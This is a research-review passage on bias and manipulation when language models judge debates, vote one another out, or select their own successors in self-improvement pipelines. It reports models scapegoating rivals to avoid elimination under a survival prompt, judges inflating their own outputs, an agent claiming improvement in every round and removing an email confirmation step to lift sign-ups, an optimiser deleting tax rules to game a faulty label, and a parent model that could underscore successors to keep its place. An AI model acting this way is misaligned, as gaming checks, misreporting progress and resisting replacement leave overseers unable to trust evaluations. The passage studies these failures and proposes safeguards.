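The survival prompt made the debaters more aggressive and less accurate, especially on tasks without a single right answer. In the essay task, the discussion drifted off topic in 81% of cases, up from 15%. The outside judge undid part of the damage on essays and proposals but halved the share of correct answers on search questions. Ma and colleagues suspect that the judge's feedback made the debaters converge too early and discouraged the guesses that search questions require.

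They also tried a biased judge, which praised one chosen debater regardless of what it wrote. Flattery then increased, most of all from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4. A judge that openly favours a related model could therefore distort the debate as well as the verdict.

#### Voting out the worst proposal

The peer vote reduced over-competition about as much as the outside judge did, but it is not impartial, because a model's vote can affect whether it stays. Suppose B has voted against C, C against A, and D against B. If A honestly votes against D, all four tie and A may have to leave, but A can avoid this by voting against B, who then leaves with two votes.

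Ma and colleagues looked for such behaviour in what the models wrote when they voted. A language model rated these texts for scapegoating, which means deliberately giving opponents bad evaluations to save oneself. Between the first and third rounds, the rating rose from 0.08 to 0.42 for essays and from 0.04 to 0.48 for proposals. Open statements about wanting to win increased even more.

These ratings suggest that some models voted strategically, but they describe the models' language, not their votes. The researchers did not check how the same models would have voted with nothing at stake. The results roughly matched a public leaderboard, with Claude Opus 4 usually voted out first and Grok 4 second, and the researchers take this as a sign that the votes followed quality. Strategic voting could produce the same pattern if voters who feared removal, like the citizens of Athens, chose a candidate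 who already attracted many votes, since that candidate is often the weakest.

Splitting the four debaters into two pairs would make a round impartial. Each pair would decide which member of the other pair has to leave, with a coin toss if its two members disagree. No debater could then affect its own survival in that round by voting. However, the two weakest debaters form a pair a third of the time, and one of them then survives while a better model is eliminated. The rule is also impartial only within a single round, because a debater may vote out the stronger member of the other pair to face a weaker opponent in the final.

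### When the judge sees the other answers

In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) tested how reading a whole debate affects the score a judge gives the final answer. A model answered a question, read statements from six simulated peers and answered again. Judges then rated the second answer from 1 to 5, once without seeing the peers' statements and once with them. Four small open-weight models served as both debaters and judges, and GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini also judged some of the answers.

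Wrong peers worsened the answers more than correct peers improved them. On TruthfulQA, the average estimated probability that an answer supported a particular false claim was 14.2% when the model simply answered a second time. It rose to 32.6% after six peers had made that claim and fell to 9.0% after six peers had given the correct answer.

The peers also changed the ratings of answers that stayed the same. Guerra and colleagues model a judge's tendency to give a high rating as

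α(θ − β) + γd,

where θ is the quality of the answer, β is the judge's strictness and α is how sharply it distinguishes good answers from bad ones. The last term applies only when the judge sees the peers. The value of d is 1 if all the peers are right, 0 if they are split and −1 if they are all wrong, so γ measures how strongly they sway the judge.

On TruthfulQA, γ was 0.64 for Mistral 7B, so it rated the same answer higher alongside correct peers and lower alongside wrong ones. Gemma, Llama and both GPT judges did the opposite, and Qwen's ratings hardly changed. Family preference does not explain this, since no judge's γ changed sign on any benchmark when the researchers removed all ratings in which judge and debater belonged to the same family.

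A debater can therefore change a rival's score without changing the rival's answer, and whether the score rises or falls depends on the judge. The experiment used scripted peers, so the effects in a real debate could be larger or smaller. One model's answer may also affect another's score in *LLMs Judge Themselves*, where each judge sees all six answers together.

Guerra and colleagues recommend comparing ratings made with and without the peers' statements. An organiser could ask for a blind rating first and then check whether the debate changes it. The drawback of relying on the blind rating alone is that judges without further information are not very accurate. They gave right answers an average rating of 3.9 and wrong answers 2.3, compared with 4.9 and 1.6 when they also saw the correct answer. A good argument in a debate might supply some of the missing information.

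When the debaters vote, an organiser can also hide who wrote each answer. *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025) found that this makes debates more trustworthy, because agents otherwise give an answer too much or too little weight depending on whether it is their own or a peer's. This distortion built up over longer debates and could grow with the number of peers. A voter that could not identify its own answer would also be unable to favour it or deliberately mark down its rivals. But a model that has defended an answer for several rounds can usually recognise it from the content.

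## Self-improvement pipelines that choose their own successors

A panel or debate usually brings together models from several developers. In a self-improvement pipeline, a single model produces its own possible replacements, and the same model or a close relative often decides which one to keep. A typical pipeline works as follows:

1. The current model, called the parent, produces several candidates. It may rewrite its own instructions, or write training data from which the developer trains new versions.
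2. A judge scores the candidates and the parent on a set of tasks.
3. The best candidate replaces the parent if it scores higher. Otherwise the parent stays.
4. The cycle starts again with whichever model won.

*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) calls this self-improvement if it runs without continuous human supervision and each round builds on the last. Full automation is still rare in published research. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers, and in nearly all of them humans check the outcomes.

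The judge can be related to the candidates in several ways:

| Judge | What it does | Relation to the candidates |
|---|---|---|
| The parent | Scores new versions of itself | Ancestor |
| A copy | Scores answers from a model with the same weights | Identical |
| A relative | Scores models that learned from its answers, or from those of a model in its family | Shared training data or family |
| A judge built within the pipeline | Learns from the parent's attempts which later attempts count as successes | Shared training data |

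### Why impartiality offers little protection

If the developer will retire the parent in any case, the parent's chance of selection is zero whatever it reports. Even a rule that lets the parent pick its favourite candidate is therefore impartial.

If the parent stays when no candidate beats it, it could keep its place by giving every candidate a low score. Letting the parent choose one challenger for an outside test would not solve this, because it could choose a weak one. In an impartial version, an outside test would first identify the candidates that beat the parent, and the parent would choose only among those.

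Lineage impartiality doesn't help either, because a lineage that supplies the parent and all the candidates is certain to win. If an outside model could also win, lineage impartiality would stop the parent's report from influencing whether that model or the lineage wins, but the report could still influence which of the lineage's own candidates is chosen.

The strict condition used in conference reviewing goes further and stops a judge from affecting the chances of any individual relative. Every candidate here is a relative of the parent, so to meet it the developer would have to ignore the parent's report. That is worth the lost information only if the report is misleading enough.

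### How a judge's errors accumulate

An early study of this problem looked at models that revise their own answers. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, had six models translate sentences, write texts containing given words and solve mathematics problems. Each model criticised its own answer, revised it, and kept the revision only if its own score for it was higher. The researchers measured bias as the average of

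model's score for its answer − true score.

A human rater scored 50 Yoruba-to-English translations per model on a 25-point scale, before any revision and again after ten rounds of revision. GPT-4's bias rose from 8.1 to 14.6 points and Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6, while the translations did not measurably improve. In one example, GPT-4 mostly swapped words for synonyms and rated its translation perfect after two revisions, but the human's rating was as low as at the start.

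The rule for keeping revisions helps explain the growth, because it keeps a revision that scores higher whether the revision fixes a mistake or hides one from the judge. This need not involve self-preference. Xu, Zhu and colleagues did not test whether the models would have overrated another model's translations just as much.

Training can make the problem much worse. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small Qwen3 model answer school mathematics problems and judge its own answers without an answer key, then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, but its accuracy stayed at about 20%.

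The gap between these figures follows from the judge's two kinds of error:

acceptance rate − accuracy = (1 − accuracy) × share of wrong answers accepted − accuracy × share of right answers rejected.

The gap can therefore never exceed the share of wrong answers. Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by not letting the model reason before answering. When a model could reason and was right 84% of the time, the gap was only 9 points. So a self-judging pipeline is most at risk on tasks the parent does badly.

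The wrong answers had also become more convincing. The original judge, which Zhou left unchanged for this test, accepted 65% of wrong answers from before the training and 89% of those from after it. If the judge and the author share weights, training can also change the judge. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) examines this danger in image models.

A single error can do lasting damage when a pipeline optimises against it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an agent that correctly flagged missing tax clauses but was marked wrong because of a faulty label. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions, which raised its score but made its work worse.

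### Training data that carries the judge's preferences

A more specific danger is preference leakage, which can arise when the parent writes the training data and then judges the models trained on it. Li and colleagues found that judges favour models that learned from the judges' own answers.

The preference can also extend to models trained indirectly on the judge's answers. Li and colleagues trained one small model on a large model's answers, then trained a second small model on the first one's answers. The large model favoured the second model almost as much as one trained directly on its own answers, even when the two rounds of training used different prompts.

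The training method made more difference. When the small models learned from the judge's choices between pairs of answers instead of from answers the judge wrote, the excess win rate fell from 23.6% to 5.2%.

If all the candidates learned equally from the parent's answers, the parent may overrate them all by a similar amount and still rank them correctly. The ranking is more likely to be wrong when one candidate learned from the parent and another from human text. The parent may then keep choosing candidates that resemble itself, and the next generation's training data will resemble it too.

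However, one generation's bias is a poor predictor of the next generation's. Yang, Hu and colleagues measured a self-preference of 22.6 points for DeepSeek-V3.2 but only 2.4 points for DeepSeek-V3-0324, an earlier model in the same series. A developer would therefore have to measure the bias of each new parent.

### When an agent mistakes stagnation for progress

A judge can also fail because it lacks information. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026), an AI agent edited a website to attract more sign-ups from simulated visitors. The agent had no direct access to the number of sign-ups. In one version, the pipeline relied on the agent's own report of whether a change had helped. In another, the judge was a stronger model that read all the files, the changes and its own earlier verdicts. In the third, the pipeline kept a change only if sign-ups rose,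 and the agent received the new figures after each round. Each version had three runs of six rounds, starting from about 33 sign-ups.

| Who decided | Share of accepted changes that did not help | Average peak in sign-ups | Average final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 56% | 95 | 77 |
| A stronger model | 44% | 100 | 87 |
| Measured sign-ups | 0% (by design) | 113 | 113 |

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds. The stronger model was more critical, but it also rejected 38% of the changes that helped. Favouritism would not explain these rejections. The judge could see, for example, that a change had made the page longer, but not how visitors would react.

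The figures the agent received in the third version do not seem to explain why that version did better. When Park and Choi withheld the figures and told the agent only whether the pipeline had kept each change, the final average was still 110.

In a second task, the files showed whether the agent had met the requirements, and the stronger model no longer accepted any useless changes. The experiment was a small pilot, but the contrast between the tasks suggests that a better judge is of limited use when the evidence is not in the text it reads.

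### A contrary result for checkable text

In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) found no sign that models defend their own drafts against valid corrections. They used instructions that a program can check, such as writing everything in capital letters. The program confirmed that a draft broke an instruction and that a proposed edit fixed it. The model that wrote the draft and a model from another family each decided whether to accept the edit.

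Across 85 drafts from four models, authors rejected 15.3% of these valid edits and the other models rejected 20.4%. The difference was −5.1 points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7), so authors may have been slightly more open to correction or no different. If authors were protecting their own work, they should have rejected more of the edits than the other models did.

The comparison has weaknesses. The outside models' rejection rates ranged from 8.8% to 43.6%, and Guey and Bougault caution that the test could have missed effects smaller than about 13 points. Accepting one small edit also differs from choosing between whole models.

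Still, the result fits the evidence on preference leakage. Li and colleagues found it weakest on mathematics questions and stronger on tasks with several acceptable answers. A parent may judge reasonably well whether a successor follows simple instructions, but much less reliably whether it writes well.

### Why a fair judge can still overstate progress

Even an unbiased judge will exaggerate a pipeline's progress if it tests the candidates on too few tasks. Some candidates get lucky, and the one with the highest score is likely to be one of them. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

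Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the average overstatement when a pipeline uses new test questions and picks the best-scoring candidate:

(1 − h²) × σ × κ.

Here σ is the spread of the candidates' measured scores, and h² is the share of the variance in those scores that reflects real differences in quality. The factor κ grows with the number of candidates, from about 1.03 for four to about 1.77 for sixteen.

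Suppose four candidates are equally good. Each score has an independent random error of 5.6 points, a plausible figure for a test with 16 questions. The best-scoring candidate will then look, on average, about 1.03 × 5.6 ≈ 5.8 points better than it is. With 256 questions, the error is a quarter as large, and the overstatement falls to about 1.4 points.

To study this in practice, Hu and Tang had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for sorting questions by type (TREC), sorting messages from bank customers (Banking77) and solving math problems. In each generation, a model wrote four new versions, and the pipeline kept the best one if it beat the current version. A program checked the answers, so no judge's preferences affected the scores. The pipeline used the same 16, 64 or 256 questions in every generation, and the researchers tested the resulting instructions on 600 other questions.

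After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of new versions were real improvements. The pipeline's final score was higher than its accuracy on the separate questions by 13 to 20 points with 16 questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

The problem is easiest to see when the starting instructions are already good. The table includes GEPA, an existing program that improves prompts automatically. All figures are gains in percentage points.

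| Pipeline and task | Reported gain, 16 questions | Real gain, 16 questions | Reported gain, 256 questions | Real gain, 256 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewriting, TREC | 12.5 | −2.2 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Self-rewriting, Banking77 | 14.1 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| GEPA, TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

Testing the starting and current versions on 64 questions that the pipeline has never used for selection removes the average bias in the reported gain and reduces the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. This takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number the smallest pipeline uses on its candidates. An error of 5.7 points is still about as large as many real gains, so confirming an improvement of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

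Requiring stronger evidence before accepting a candidate did not improve the pipelines overall. On TREC, a strict statistical test with 16 questions missed most of the available gain because it also rejected real improvements.

#### Telling noise from bias

More questions reduce selection noise but not a judge's bias. To separate the two, a developer can have the same judge score the winner on new questions. If the score drops, selection noise probably inflated the first score. The developer can then grade the same new answers against an answer key, and any difference between that grade and the judge's new score is the judge's error.

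An unchanged copy of the parent is another useful control, because any apparent progress must be noise. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, tested one untrained model twice on the same 200 mathematics problems, taking one answer per problem each time. The model appeared to have learned to solve six problems and forgotten how to solve nine. These changes almost disappeared when the researchers estimated its success rate from 128 answers per problem.

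### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it needs | What it corrects | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable outcomes | A program or measurement that shows success | The judge's bias | Selection noise, or measuring the wrong thing |
| Held-out tests | New tasks and a reliable way to score them | Selection noise and gains limited to familiar tasks | Bias, if the old judge scores the new tasks |
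| Judges from at least two other lineages | Unrelated models and knowledge of their training data | Favouritism towards the parent's lineage | Errors that all the judges share |
| An outside prediction | The name of one candidate before any votes | Some of the accuracy that an impartial rule gives up | Biases that the voters share |

#### Checkable outcomes

A program that can check the answers is the best replacement for a related judge. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, accuracy rose by three points and the gap between acceptance and accuracy did not grow.

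However, the measure must capture what the developer wants. In Park and Choi's experiment, the agent removed the email confirmation step. Sign-ups rose, so the pipeline that relied on measured sign-ups accepted the change. The stronger model had rejected the same kind of change because it might only add unverified accounts.

#### Held-out tests

A candidate can truly improve on the pipeline's own tasks and get worse elsewhere. Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Keep or Roll Back?*, therefore split the exaggeration in a reported gain into two parts:

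reported gain − real gain on new tasks = judge error + transfer gap.

The judge error is the difference between the reported gain and the real gain on the pipeline's own tasks. The transfer gap is the part of that real gain that does not carry over to new tasks.

Judge error was the main problem in the robot experiments, where the pipeline's judge accepted 65 of 196 failed attempts as successes in one generation. In simulated driving, the main problem was often the transfer gap. Of 15 candidates that did worse in a city the pipeline had never used, 8 had improved on the pipeline's own data, so even a perfect judge of that data would have kept them.

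The proposed remedy is a test that the pipeline cannot see or influence. It runs the parent and the candidate under the same new conditions, one pair of runs at a time, until the evidence clearly favours one of them or the budget runs out. If the result is unclear, the parent stays. The test limits the chance of a wrong verdict to 5% per decision, so a pipeline with 20 generations should expect at most one wrong verdict. Among driving candidates whose real change was known, it accepted 11 of the 12 that had improved and none of the 59 that had got worse.

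The developer must draw new conditions for each generation. If the pipeline keeps selecting on the same hidden tasks, it will start to favour candidates that happen to do well on them.

#### Judges from other lineages

A single outside judge would replace the parent's preferences with its own, and after many generations the candidates might become tailored to that judge. If the developer uses judges from two other lineages, it can require both to prefer the new version and look more closely when they disagree.

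This helps against favouritism but less against convincing mistakes. Zhou gave the trained model's wrong answers to judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. All three accepted the same wrong answer 55% of the time. The figure would still have been 47% if their errors had been independent, so the main problem was how easily each judge was fooled.

Asking a judge to solve the problem before using the proposed answer reduced the share of wrong answers accepted from 72% to 1%, even though the judge was the same model. But this judge could solve about 93% of the problems, because it was allowed to reason and the answering model was not. A parent that judges successors at the limit of its own ability would not have this advantage.

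An outside model can also help by supplying training data. Xu, Yan and colleagues looked at 22 competition problems that their model almost never solved. Training on a stronger outside model's solutions improved its results on 8 to 11 of them, compared with at most two for three kinds of self-training. But because of preference leakage, an outside model that has supplied the candidates' training data is no longer a neutral judge of them.

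#### An outside prediction

An outside prediction requires the least information, because the predictor only has to name one candidate. The candidates could then vote on one another under the permutation mechanism, with the predicted candidate last in the order.

The rule's guarantees cover only the candidates' votes. Candidates from one lineage may share the parent's preferences, so the one they favour may not be the best model. The prediction is therefore most useful if it comes from a small held-out test, which the developer must finish before the vote. If the developer has little confidence in the votes, it would do better to put the effort into a larger test and choose the successor from the results.
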